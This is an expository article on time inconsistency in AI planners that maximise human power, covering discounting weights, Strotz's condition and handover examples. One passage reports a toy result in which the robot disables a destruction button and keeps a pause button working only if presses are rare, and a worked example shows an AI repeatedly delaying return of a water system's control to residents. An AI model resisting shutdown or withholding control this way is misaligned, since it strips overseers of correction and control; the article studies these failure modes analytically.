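# Time inconsistency in AI systems that plan for future human power

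## Human power as an AI objective and the weights on later dates

A planner is time-inconsistent if its ranking of plans changes merely because time passes. For example, it might judge a plan best on Monday and reject it on Thursday, having learned nothing new. Economists have studied this problem in people since 1955, when Robert Strotz analysed consumers who depart from their own spending plans. It can also arise in an artificial intelligence (AI) system that plans ahead, including one whose task is to protect or increase human power. Human power here means the ability of one person, or of everyone, to attain a wide range of possible goals. An AI with that task has to decide how much weight to give power next year relative to power today, and some weightings lead it to make plans that it will later drop.

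### Why power and not preferences

The more familiar proposal is for an AI to learn what people want and help them get it. In an assistance game, a standard formal version of this idea, the AI starts out unsure of a person's goals and learns them through interaction. Heitzig and Potham (2026) object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that this assumes a true utility function (a fixed numerical ranking of outcomes) that the AI can identify. They argue that human goals change and that the same behaviour fits many different goals.

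A theorem by Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, makes the second half of that objection more precise. Inverse reinforcement learning works back from someone's behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. Suppose the weight a person gives to future rewards does not fall by a constant factor per period, as behavioural studies suggest is true of people. Then, in nearly all the environments the theorem covers, a second set of rewards explains the behaviour equally well, but a different course of action can be best under it. This ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. The theorem concerns only observed behaviour, so an AI could still ask people what they want. But questions interrupt people, which is one reason Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*,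 looked for a way to help people without guessing their goals.

One study tested a coding assistant that uses a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of a program is. The assistant learns to write the predictable stretch and stop where the programmer faces a real choice. The 18 participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. This is decent evidence that an assistant can help without guessing the user's goals, but thin evidence about larger settings, since a coding session has one user and a horizon of minutes.

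When an AI's actions affect more than one person, an objective based on human power must specify whose power counts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) introduces a set of tests in gridworlds (small simulated environments made of cells), where an assistant shares the space with a user and a bystander, and tracks the power of each as the assistant learns. An assistant that serves only its user has no reason to preserve the bystander's options, which is a good reason to measure everyone's power, as Heitzig and Potham do.

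Heitzig and Potham's approach still requires some guesswork. The AI needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would behave given each one. If the list splits one kind of goal into many variants, the AI will give that kind too much weight. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this problem and suggest, as one remedy, treating every possible state of the world as a possible goal. They also see room for a compromise in which the AI forms beliefs about people's actual goals and gives the likelier ones more weight.

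### From one goal to long-term power

The construction has five steps, each built on the one before. It starts from a world model, which lists the possible states, the actions open to people and to the AI (the "robot"), and the probabilities of what happens next. A goal is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in.

The first quantity is C(g), a person's capability to attain goal g:

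C(g) = 1 if g already holds; otherwise C(g) = γₕ × the expected value of C(g) one step later.

If the world has reached an end state without g, C(g) is 0. The factor γₕ lies between 0 and 1, so C is a probability of success discounted for delay. For example, certain success after three steps gives γₕ³. The expectation averages over the person's likely behaviour (including mistakes), other people's behaviour, and the robot's own later behaviour, so the power people have now depends partly on what the robot will do later.

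One person's power, I, adds up the capabilities over all possible goals and converts the total to bits:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

Ignoring delay, a sure choice among k goals is worth log₂ k bits, so two goals are worth one bit and four are worth two. The exponent ζ must exceed 1, which makes unreliable options count for less, and Heitzig and Potham favour 2. With ζ = 2, four goals that a person can each attain with probability one half add up to 4 × (1/2)² = 1, or zero bits, the same score as having one fixed outcome whatever one does.

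Adding options can lower a person's power on Heitzig and Potham's measure, but never on the older information-theoretic measure, usually called "empowerment", which Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. Empowerment is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states that follow, or roughly how much the best use of those actions could determine what happens. Heitzig and Potham's measure can fall because people choose less accurately from long menus. In their model, the best menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how reliably the person picks the right one. For β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19 options.

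The present power of all people, P, combines the individual scores:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), summed over people, with ξ above 0.

Each person contributes 2^(−ξI) to the sum, which shrinks as that person's power grows. The sum therefore measures total powerlessness, and P rises as the sum falls. People with little power contribute the most, and someone with unlimited power contributes nothing.

For example, if Ana can bring about any one of four goals and Ben either of two, she has 2 bits of power and he has 1. With ξ = 1, their terms add up to 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75, and P is 0.415 bits. If Ben loses his last choice, his term rises to 1 and P drops below zero, however much power Ana gains. A larger ξ gives more weight to a person's last bit. At ξ = 3, no gain to seven other people who start with one bit each can make up for taking one person from one bit to none. Heitzig and Potham concede that this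 may look extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

Next comes T, the power along a trajectory, meaning one particular course of events from now on:

T = −log₂ [ 2^(−ηP₀) + γᵣ 2^(−ηP₁) + γᵣ² 2^(−ηP₂) + … ]

P₀ is present power now, P₁ is present power one period later, and so on. The robot's factor γᵣ, also between 0 and 1, is separate from γₕ and sets how much later power counts. The parameter η sets how strongly the robot should avoid periods when human power is low.

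In the example of Ana and Ben, with η = 1 and two periods, a steady plan keeps Ana at 2 bits and Ben at 1 bit throughout. A rising plan gives each of them 1 bit now and 2 bits in the next period. Both plans contain six bits in all. Powerlessness is 0.75 in each period under the steady plan, and 1 and then 0.5 under the rising plan. The plans would tie at 1.5 if the two periods counted equally, so the weight on the second period alone decides between them. With γᵣ = 0.9, the totals are 1.425 for the steady plan and 1.45 for the rising plan, and the steady plan wins with a T of −0.51 against −0.54. Negative values of T are normal here and stand for net disempowerment.

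Heitzig and Potham's axioms also allow a plain weighted sum of P over time. Under that rule, the rising plan scores 0.9 and the steady plan 0.79, which reverses their ranking. Heitzig and Potham chose the curved formula because they want the AI to even out power between periods.

Long-term power, L, covers the case where the robot does not know which trajectory will come about:

L = −log₂ of the expected value of 2^(−ρT)

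where ρ, also above 0, governs aversion to uncertainty. The robot then favours actions that lead to states with high L, though only "softly": better actions get higher probability, and a parameter βᵣ sets how much higher. The softness is a hedge against errors in the measure. As βᵣ grows, the rule approaches one that always takes the best action, which is the simplest case for studying whether plans hold.

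Heitzig and Potham derive several results about how such an AI would behave in toy situations. For example, the robot asks for confirmation before it acts on an order and commits itself to predictable behavior where it can. In a less reassuring calculation, people have 100 bits of power while the robot runs and 90 while it is paused, with γᵣ at 0.99. The robot then disables a button that would destroy it, unless people are very unlikely to use that button. It leaves the pause button working only if it expects people to press it with a probability below about 1/11 per period. Heitzig and Potham reply that such effects occur only when they raise aggregate human power as measured by L, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. That reply depends on L being a good measure, and they themselves call for independent attempts to break the approach.

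*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version, relied less on axioms. It defined the objective as an expected sum of rewards for aggregate power, each multiplied by a power of γᵣ, and modelled people as planning for the worst action the robot had not ruled out. In its gridworld test, a locked door stood between a person and a goal unknown to the robot. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside. A test on one small map with one person cannot show how the objective would perform among many people, but it does show that the power measure alone can lead a robot to give useful help.

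### Weights on later dates

The powers of γᵣ in the formula for T are weights, by which a planner multiplies each date's score before adding the scores up. In a plain sum the score is human power itself, while in T it is 2^(−ηP), which the planner tries to keep small. The ranking of fully predictable plans depends on the weighted sum in both cases, so the same questions about the weights apply.

A planner can attach weights to dates in two ways. Calendar-dated weights are fixed for each date, so if 2030 has weight 0.8 and 2031 has weight 0.6, they keep those weights as 2030 approaches. Time-distance weights depend on how far a date is from the present, so the weight of 2030 changes every year. Heitzig and Potham use time-distance weights, since each evaluation of L starts counting from the current period.

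Three families of time-distance weights matter most.

Exponential weights are multiplied by the same factor d each period: 1, d, d², d³ and so on. Heitzig and Potham write this factor as γᵣ, and their axioms for adding power over time allow only exponential weights.

Hyperbolic weights fall steeply at first and slowly later. Skalse and Abate write the weight on a date t periods away as 1/(1 + kt), which in the simplest case, k = 1, is 1/(1 + t). The sum of these weights, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so a planner that uses them over an endless future can assign infinite value to every plan. Skalse and Abate avoid this by mainly studying processes that must end, and Heitzig and Potham's model is also finite.

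Quasi-hyperbolic weights fall by a constant factor d at each date, with an extra drop by a factor b, below 1, between the present and the first later date. The weights are 1, bd, bd², bd³ and so on. David Laibson named them in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), where he used them to model people who try to bind their own future spending. He took the formula from a 1968 model by Phelps and Pollak of how much one generation cares about the next. That model is closer to this topic than household saving is, because an AI that manages human power over decades also trades off one generation against another.

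The table sets the three side by side for a date t periods away. Each ratio divides a weight by the one before it.

| t | Exponential, d = 0.9 | Ratio | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + t) | Ratio | Quasi-hyperbolic, b = 0.5, d = 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.90 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.90 | 0.333 | 0.67 | 0.405 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.90 | 0.250 | 0.75 | 0.365 | 0.90 |
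| 4 | 0.656 | 0.90 | 0.200 | 0.80 | 0.328 | 0.90 |

The ratios between successive weights matter more than the weights themselves. A ratio of 0.9 means that one more period of delay reduces the value by a tenth. With exponential weights, this reduction is the same whenever the delay starts. With hyperbolic weights, a one-period delay reduces the value by half if it starts now, by a fifth if it starts three periods away, and by about one percent if it starts a hundred periods away. With quasi-hyperbolic weights, only the first period of delay causes a large reduction.

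If a planner weights dates by their distance from the present, any two fixed dates move up this table as time passes. Under hyperbolic weights, the ratio of date 4's weight to date 3's is 0.80 today but falls to 0.50 when date 3 arrives. Under exponential weights, the ratio stays at 0.90.

### Replanning

Time inconsistency would not affect a machine that computed one plan at the start and carried it out without revising it. Most planning systems instead replan, which means that at each date they compute the best plan from the current date and state and take its first action. A chess program, for example, searches again after every move because the opponent may have done something unexpected. The policy that Heitzig and Potham propose fits this pattern, since the robot's choice in each state depends on long-term power as evaluated from that state.

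Replanning lets a system change its plan when something unexpected happens, but a change is more troubling when events go exactly as the system foresaw. Suppose a system plans for human power over many periods and takes the first step. The next period looks just as predicted, and the system plans again with weights that now start from the new date. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that with some commonly used weights, an agent will change its plan in this situation, sometimes with very poor results. An AI in charge of human power might plan a step that requires sacrifice some years from now, and then abandon it when it replans, even though people are counting on it.

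## When a plan for human power reverses itself

Suppose an AI can secure 16 points of human power on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday, but not both. A point is one unit of whatever score the AI adds up over time. The AI chooses on Tuesday and gives a date t days away the weight 1/(1 + t).

On Monday, the AI gives Tuesday a weight of 1/2 and Wednesday a weight of 1/3. Tuesday's 16 points are worth 8 and Wednesday's 30 points are worth 10, so the AI plans to wait for Wednesday. On Tuesday, the weights are 1 and 1/2. The 16 points are now worth 16 and the 30 points are worth 15, so the AI takes the 16 points, even though it has learned nothing since Monday. It switches because the value of the 16 points doubled while the value of the 30 points grew by only half.

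The numbers come from *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019), which used payments instead of human power. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's.) With exponential weights, the AI compares 16d with 30d² on Monday, and 16 with 30d on Tuesday. Dividing Monday's two values by d gives Tuesday's, so the option with the higher value on Monday also has the higher value on Tuesday. With d = 0.9, the AI plans to wait and does wait. With d = 0.5, it takes the 16 points as it had planned, though that choice may be short-sighted.

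Hyperbolic weights cause a reversal only in some choices. If Tuesday offers 16 points, the AI changes its mind only when Wednesday offers between 24 and 32. Below 24 it takes Tuesday's points as planned, and above 32 it waits as planned. The range widens when the AI plans further ahead. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) gives the ratio between neighbouring weights as 10/11 for dates nine and ten periods away. Nine days ahead, the AI would therefore plan to wait an extra day for any gain above 10 percent, but on the day itself it would wait only if the score more than doubled.

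### The definition

*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines a planner as time-consistent if, in every situation it could face, the set of best plans is the same whichever date's weights it uses. A plan is a rule that gives an action for every course events might take. A planner that switches between two plans tied for best is therefore still consistent.

Because consistency must hold "in every situation", it is a property of the weights, and a good record in one setting does not establish it. Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, ran a simulated agent that could take a reward of 4 at any step or work for six steps towards a reward of 1,000. They counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the plan the agent had made one step earlier. With exponential weights, they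 found no inconsistent actions at any of ten settings. With hyperbolic weights, they found none at ten of eleven settings, but at the other, all 200 actions in the run were inconsistent. At each step of that run, the agent took the small reward and planned to start working towards the large one at the next step.

Lamont and colleagues may have mislabelled the settings in that experiment. They report that the agent became more far-sighted as they raised the hyperbolic parameter, but a higher value in their formula makes an agent less patient. Still, the pattern fits the arithmetic of the Tuesday choice, where weights that allow reversals produce one only if the scores fall in a certain range.

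### Time distance, calendar dates and Strotz's condition

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who spreads a fixed stock of goods over a period of time. The consumer picks the best plan today but can reconsider later. Strotz concluded that the consumer would generally not keep to the plan, even if everything turned out as expected.

Strotz traced the problem to a distinction that earlier writers had commonly overlooked, between weighting a future event by how far away it is and weighting it by its calendar date. In his example, someone may care about drinking champagne next September 26 because that date is a certain distance away, or because it is their birthday. His formula allows for both by multiplying a weight for distance by a score that can depend on the date. Only the weight for distance can cause a reversal. For example,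 counting human power double in every election month would not by itself make an AI abandon a plan.

Strotz worked in continuous time and used calculus. The result is easier to see with separate periods. Let w(n) be the weight on a date n periods from the present, with w(0) = 1 and all weights positive. A planner that reuses these weights at every date gives date t the weight w(t − k) when the current date is k. Let r(n) be the ratio between neighbouring weights:

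r(n) = w(n + 1) / w(n)

Strotz's condition is that the planner is consistent in every choice problem if, and only if, r(n) is the same for all n.

A constant ratio is enough for consistency. If every ratio equals d, then w(n) = dⁿ, and at date k the weight on date t is

d^(t − k) = d^(−k) × d^t

At date 0, the planner gave date t the weight d^t. Moving to date k multiplies the weights on all remaining dates by the same positive number, d^(−k), so every plan's future score changes by that factor and the ranking stays the same. Scores from past dates don't affect the ranking because they are the same for every plan still open.

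A constant ratio is also necessary. If the ratios are not all equal, two successive ratios differ, say r(n) and r(n + 1). A planner with these ratios could face a choice between x points at date n + 1 and y points at date n + 2.

- At date 0, the planner prefers the y points if y × w(n + 2) is greater than x × w(n + 1), which means that r(n + 1) is greater than x/y.
- At date 1, both options are one period closer. The planner now prefers the y points if r(n) is greater than x/y.

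If x/y lies between r(n) and r(n + 1), the planner prefers one option at date 0 and the other at date 1, although neither option has changed. Whenever the two ratios differ, some choice of x and y therefore produces a reversal.

The Tuesday choice is the case n = 0. The ratios are r(0) = 1/2 and r(1) = 2/3, and x/y is 16/30, or about 0.53, which lies between them.

In Strotz's example, someone dividing their spending between 1957 and 1958 makes the same decision in 1956 and in 1957 if the relative importance of the two years is the same at both dates. He also showed that this result holds for whatever score the planner adds up, however complicated, so long as the present date enters the calculation only through the weights. The condition therefore covers both a plain sum of human power and the formula for T, which adds up powerlessness.

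A planner that weights all periods equally is also consistent, because its ratio d is always 1. Its total may be infinite, however, if the future has no end.

### Weights that change as the planner ages

Lattimore and Hutter extended the condition to planners that use a different set of weights at each date. Write d(k, t) for the weight that a planner at date k puts on date t. They proved that the planner is consistent if, and only if, for each date k there is a positive number α(k) such that

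d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

The planner may raise or lower all its weights on the remaining dates, but only by the same factor. The proof that this condition is necessary again uses a choice between a reward at one date and another reward at a later date.

Strotz's condition follows from the theorem. Suppose the planner reuses its weights, so that every weight moves one date along as time passes. At date 2, the planner then gives date t + 1 the same weight that it gave date t at date 1. By the theorem, this weight also equals α(2) times the weight that the planner gave date t + 1 at date 1. Each of the original weights is therefore 1/α(2) times the one before it, so the weights are exponential.

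But a planner that does not reuse its weights can be consistent in many more ways. Lattimore and Hutter's main example gives date t the weight t^(−β), with β above 1, where t counts from the start of the planner's life. These weights fall more and more slowly, as hyperbolic weights do, but each date keeps the same weight as time passes, so the planner keeps to its plans. The distance it looks ahead also grows roughly in proportion to its age.

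The same change would prevent the reversal in the Tuesday example. If the AI kept Monday's weights of 1/2 for Tuesday and 1/3 for Wednesday, it would still compare 8 with 10 on Tuesday morning, and it would wait. The hyperbolic curve causes the reversal only because the AI restarts it every day.

Instructions that sound alike can differ in whether they make an AI consistent over time. An AI that cares equally about every year until 2050 and not at all about later years is consistent. An AI that cares only about the next 25 years, and equally about each, is inconsistent, because in 2026 it ignores 2051, but in 2027 it gives 2051 as much weight as the other years it counts. A rolling horizon like this is probably more natural to ask for, and planning programs that search a fixed number of steps ahead have one built in.

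One practical drawback of tying weights to fixed dates is that the planner must keep track of time, because the best action in a given state can depend on the date. Moghimi and colleagues built a learning agent that keeps the weights of its starting date and follows a policy that changes over time. An earlier design by Fedus and colleagues used hyperbolic weights but a single policy for all dates. The newer agents performed better on Atari video games, so the difference can matter in practice.

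The theorem also concerns one planner with one starting date. Suppose two AIs, launched in 2026 and 2030, use the weights 1/(1 + t), each counting t in years from its own launch. Each keeps to its own plans. But the older AI gives 2031 a weight of 1/6 and 2032 a weight of 1/7, while the younger gives them 1/2 and 1/3. If the younger AI takes over the older one's work, it may drop a plan the older one would have carried out. Developers replace their systems often, so people who rely on such a plan would need the successor to inherit the weights as well as the task.

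Small departures from consistency, such as those caused by rounding errors in exponential weights, do little damage. Lattimore and Hutter's earlier paper bounds how much a planner loses, judged by its weights at the start, when it replans with changing weights. The loss is at most the sum of the differences between the weights it uses at different dates, plus a margin for the distant future that can be as small as one likes.

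### Stationarity and using one rule throughout

Economists often test for time inconsistency by checking a different property, stationarity. Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse.

- **Stationarity** concerns a planner's ranking on a single date. If it prefers 30 points on Wednesday to 16 on Tuesday, it also prefers 30 points on Wednesday of next week to 16 on Tuesday of next week. Pushing both options back by the same amount never changes the ranking.
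- **Time invariance** means using the same rule at every date. If the planner prefers 30 points in two days to 16 points tomorrow when someone asks on Monday, it gives the same answer on any other day.
- **Time consistency** means that the planner ranks the same dated options in the same way whenever it considers them.

Halevy proved that any two of these imply the third. For example, suppose a planner is stationary and time-invariant, and on Monday it prefers a larger number of points on Wednesday to a smaller number on Tuesday. Time invariance implies that on Tuesday it would prefer the larger number on Thursday to the smaller number on Wednesday. Stationarity implies that moving both options one day earlier doesn't change this ranking. So on Tuesday the planner still prefers the larger number on Wednesday to the smaller number that day, which makes it time-consistent.

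A planner can also have just one of the three properties:

| Weights | Same rule at every date | Stationary | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, same factor throughout | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1/(1 + t), counted from the present | Yes | No | No |
| 1/(1 + t), counted from a fixed date | No | No | Yes |
| Exponential, but with a factor that changes | No | Yes | No |

The last row shows that an AI can reverse its plan even if its weights are exponential on both days. Suppose an AI uses d = 0.9 on Monday, and its developer lowers the factor to 0.5 overnight. On Monday, the AI compares discounted values of 14.4 and 24.3 and plans to wait. On Tuesday, it compares 16 with 15 and takes the smaller, earlier amount.

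Heitzig and Potham's objective belongs in the first row, at least for fully predictable plans. One of their axioms, prefix independence, requires that adding the same first period to two courses of events not change how they rank. This is stationarity applied to whole courses of events. Because they also use the same formula at every date, consistency follows. Hyperbolic weights would violate the axiom, as the Tuesday example shows. Viewed from Tuesday, 16 points at once beat 30 a day later, but adding an identical Monday before both options makes the 30 points win.

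When an AI serves many people, its choice between consistency and time invariance can affect fairness. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) studies a planner that adds up the interests of people who all have exponential weights but differ in patience. Such a planner cannot be stationary, so it must give up either consistency or time invariance. To stay consistent, it has to multiply each person's influence by that person's discount factor every period. Suppose two people start with equal influence and have factors of 0.9 and 0.5. After five periods, the patient one has 95 percent of the influence. If the planner instead keeps their influence equal, it may reverse its plans. Millner and Heal prefer consistency when a group decides for itself, but they find time invariance more plausible as a description of choices made by successive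 generations. An AI that manages human power over decades may face both kinds of decision.

Halevy's experiment shows that the distinction also matters for testing. He asked students to choose between a payment and a slightly different one a week later, both when the earlier payment was immediate and when it was four weeks away (five in a second version). He asked them again once those weeks had passed. More than half of the 176 students he analysed were time-consistent, but a quarter of those did not have stationary preferences. About half of the inconsistent students did. A test on a single day, which compares near choices with distant ones, would have misjudged many of the students.

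To find out whether an AI reverses its plans, a tester should therefore have it rank the same dated plans on two different dates. Some of the students may have changed their answers because they needed cash in the meantime, as Halevy himself notes. Software is easier to test because testers can run the same system twice from the same state and change only the clock.

### Reversals and new information

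In the reversal Strotz described, the consumer drops yesterday's plan even though his tastes have not changed unexpectedly and he has learned nothing new about the future. In Strotz's words, "to-day he is a different person with a new discount function".

Complete plans make it possible to tell the two kinds of change apart. Suppose an AI plans on Monday to return control of a system to people on Thursday, unless an audit on Wednesday finds that they are not ready. If the audit finds a problem and the AI keeps control, it has followed its plan. It has reversed the plan if the audit finds no problem but it keeps control anyway because it now gives more weight to the downsides of a handover on Thursday. An outsider who sees only that Thursday passed without a handover cannot tell which happened. It would therefore help if the AI recorded its whole plan in advance, including the conditions under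 which it would act differently. Unforeseen events would remain a problem, because no plan covers them and the AI could always cite one as a reason for changing course.

Changed circumstances can also look like a reversal. The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* describes someone who likes an occasional glass of wine but not one every day. They want wine today because they had none yesterday, but they don't want it in ten days because they know they will have some in nine. This breaks stationarity, but there is no conflict over time, since on day ten they will still agree that they should skip the wine. Likewise, an AI may want to consult the public this week but not in ten weeks, because it has already scheduled a consultation for week nine. Finding a real reversal requires comparing whole plans, including what comes before and after the choice.

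Planning errors can also make an agent change its plan. In Lamont and colleagues' simulation, an agent with exponential weights and d = 0.5 sometimes switched between the small reward and the large one. They attributed this to the inaccuracy of its search, because the two options were almost equally good at that setting. Better computation would help this agent but not the AI in the Tuesday example, which calculates correctly on both days.

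### The handover example

Reversals matter most when a plan requires a sacrifice before it brings benefits. For example, suppose an AI runs a city's water supply and can return control to the residents. The example uses invented scores for human power over six periods, numbered 0 to 5. Keeping control scores 0 in every period. Handing it over lowers the score by 14 points in the period when it happens, because services suffer while people learn to run the system, and adds 10 points in each later period. The AI can hand over control only once and cannot take it back.

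The AI gives the current period a weight of 1 and every later period a weight of 1/2. These are quasi-hyperbolic weights with b = 1/2 and d = 1. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes that weights of this form approximate hyperbolic ones while keeping the mathematics manageable. They also make the cause of any reversal easy to find here, because the present is the only period treated differently.

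In period 0, handing over at once has a cost of 14 at full weight and brings 10 points in each of five later periods at half weight:

−14 + 1/2 × 50 = 11

If the AI waits until period 1, it loses one period of gains, but the cost also gets half weight:

1/2 × (−14) + 1/2 × 40 = 13

The best plan in period 0 is therefore to hand over in period 1. Then period 1 arrives, exactly as the AI expected. Handing over now has a cost at full weight and four periods of gains:

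−14 + 1/2 × 40 = 6

Waiting until period 2 gives

1/2 × (−14) + 1/2 × 30 = 8

so the AI now prefers to wait. The table gives the value of every possible plan. Its last column shows what an AI would calculate in period 0 if it gave all periods the same weight.

| Handover in period | Value seen from period 0 | Value seen from period 1 | Value with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | – | 36 |
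| 1 | **13** | 6 | 26 |
| 2 | 8 | **8** | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 5 | −7 | −7 | −14 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the AI hands over at once, for a value of 36. Each period of delay would lose 10 points of human power and only postpone the 14-point loss.

The reversal follows from Strotz's condition. Handing over in period 1 instead of period 2 loses 14 points in period 1. It is 24 points better in period 2, because people gain 10 points and the AI avoids the 14-point loss of handing over then. After that, the two plans are the same. The earlier handover is therefore better if the weight on period 2, divided by the weight on period 1, is above 14/24, or about 0.58. Seen from period 0, both periods have weight 1/2, so the ratio is 1 and the AI plans to hand over in period 1. Seen from period 1, the ratio is 1/2, so the AI prefers to wait. If it gave later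 periods a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5, the ratio would stay above the threshold, and the AI would hand over in period 0.

No AI with exponential weights would plan a delayed handover in this example, because its ratio is always d. If d is above 14/24, an earlier handover always beats a later one, so the AI hands over at once or not at all. If d is 14/24 or less, no handover is worth its cost. In both cases, the AI decides in period 0 and has no reason to revise the decision. A very impatient AI of this kind would keep control for good, which may be worse for people than a reversal, but they would know the outcome from the start.

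In other cases, an AI can have good reasons to hand over power later, such as a cost that will fall once people have had some training. In this example, the cost and the yearly gain never change. In period 0, the plan to hand over in period 1 appeals to the AI only because the cost is still in the future, and that reason is gone when period 1 begins. When the AI hands over, if ever, depends on how it deals with its own reversals. If it keeps replanning without foreseeing them, it never hands over. If it can bind itself in advance, it hands over in period 1. If it predicts what it would later choose, it hands over at once.

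## Where non-exponential weights come from

The handover example assumed that the AI had non-exponential weights. A real developer could get such weights by choosing different axioms, by averaging over people or over risks, or by building a planner that forecasts badly or looks only a few steps ahead. Some of these methods lead to reversals, while others produce weights that look hyperbolic but never change a plan as long as the AI handles them correctly.

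### Dropping an axiom

Heitzig and Potham derive exponential weights from eight axioms about T, the power along a trajectory. Under three of them, T depends only on the aggregate power in each period, rises continuously with it, and ranks two trajectories without regard to any period in which they have equal power. A theorem that Gérard Debreu published in 1959 then implies that

T = F( f₀(P₀) + f₁(P₁) + f₂(P₂) + … )

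where F and every f are increasing functions. Each period makes a separate contribution, but the functions can differ from period to period, so the weights could still follow any pattern. A fourth axiom, that adding a final period of unlimited power changes nothing, ensures that the functions don't depend on how long the trajectory is.

Prefix independence means that adding the same period to the front of two trajectories doesn't change how they rank. The added period moves every other period one place later, so f₁, f₂ and so on must rank any sequence as f₀, f₁ and so on did. By a 1960 result of Tjalling Koopmans, each function must then equal the previous one times a fixed factor, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

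If every period uses the same score and only the weights w(0), w(1) and w(2) differ, the planner trades the first period's score against the second's at the rate w(1)/w(0). Adding an identical period at the front makes the rate for the same two scores w(2)/w(1). The ranking stays the same for all scores only if the two rates are equal, which is Strotz's condition again.

The factor could still be 1 or more. Impatience, another of the axioms, rules this out by requiring that a trajectory improve when a higher score moves to the front. If y is greater than x, then

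w(0)y + w(1)x > w(0)x + w(1)y

which simplifies to (w(0) − w(1))(y − x) > 0. So w(0) must exceed w(1), and the factor is below 1. The last two axioms concern the shape of the score and leave the weights alone.

Without prefix independence, the other seven axioms allow non-exponential weights. The hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t), applied to the same score, satisfy all seven. So do the weights 1, 1/2, 3, because Heitzig and Potham's impatience axiom compares only the first two periods. They describe most of their axioms about time as standard and give no separate argument for prefix independence, but a developer might well reject it. Someone who thinks that people alive today have a special claim on the AI may want an extra drop in weight between the present and everything later, which quasi-hyperbolic weights provide. Even then, the AI would reverse its plans only if it restarted its weights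 at every date.

A developer could instead let the discount factor depend on the state of the world. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, relies on a theorem that a rational and time-consistent agent can have a discount factor that varies with the state and the action. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* points to economic models that already use state-dependent discount factors.

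For example, suppose an AI uses a discount factor of 0.9 in normal times and 0.5 during an emergency, and it knows on Monday that Tuesday will be an emergency. On Monday, 16 points on Tuesday are worth 0.9 × 16 = 14.4 and 30 points on Wednesday are worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 30 = 13.5, so the AI plans to take the 16 points. On Tuesday it compares 16 with 0.5 × 30 = 15 and still takes the 16 points, because its plan already allowed for the lower factor. The AI did reverse its plan when a developer lowered the factor from 0.9 to 0.5 overnight, because on Monday it had expected to go on using 0.9.

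### Different weights for different people

In their main formula, Heitzig and Potham combine everyone's power in each period and then apply a single factor, γᵣ. An appendix gives an alternative in the opposite order. The AI first works out each person's power over their lifetime, using a separate factor for that person, and then combines the people:

L(person) = −log₂ of the expected value of [ Σ γ(person)^t × 2^(−ηI(t)) ]^ρ

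L′ = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξL(person)), summed over people

Here I(t) is the person's power t periods from now. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a person's life expectancy could inform their factor.

If ρ and ξ are both 1, the formula reduces to a sum of everyone's expected powerlessness, 2^(−ηI), which the AI minimises, weighting each person's future by that person's factor. Suppose Ana's factor is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.5, and the AI's choices affect them equally. The AI then uses the average of their weights to choose between plans.

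| Periods away | Ana | Ben | Average | Ratio to the previous average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.250 | 0.530 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.427 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.063 | 0.359 | 0.84 |

Ana's and Ben's weights are both exponential, but their average is not. Ben's weights soon become negligible, so the ratio of each average weight to the one before it climbs towards Ana's 0.9.

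Suppose the AI can reduce each person's powerlessness by 0.10 in period 1 or by 0.14 in period 2. In period 0, the AI values the earlier reduction at 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.070 per person and the later one at 0.53 × 0.14 = 0.074, so it plans to wait. If it restarts the weights in period 1, it compares 0.10 with 0.7 × 0.14 = 0.098 and takes the earlier reduction.

Ana's discount factor favors the later reduction at both dates, and Ben's favors the earlier one. But their relative influence changes, as in the conflict between consistency and equal influence that Millner and Heal described. Seen from period 0, Ana has 64 percent of the influence over what happens from period 1 on, but restarting the weights cuts her share to half.

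The main formula avoids the problem because it has only one factor for the robot. Heitzig and Potham give four reasons for preferring it, including that it provides a measure of humanity's power at each moment and that it suits standard learning methods. Consistency isn't among the four, though it seems at least as good a reason. The factor γₕ makes slow success count for less in a person's capability to attain a goal. It can differ between people without causing this kind of reversal, because it affects a state's score, which is the same whether the AI computes it today or next year.

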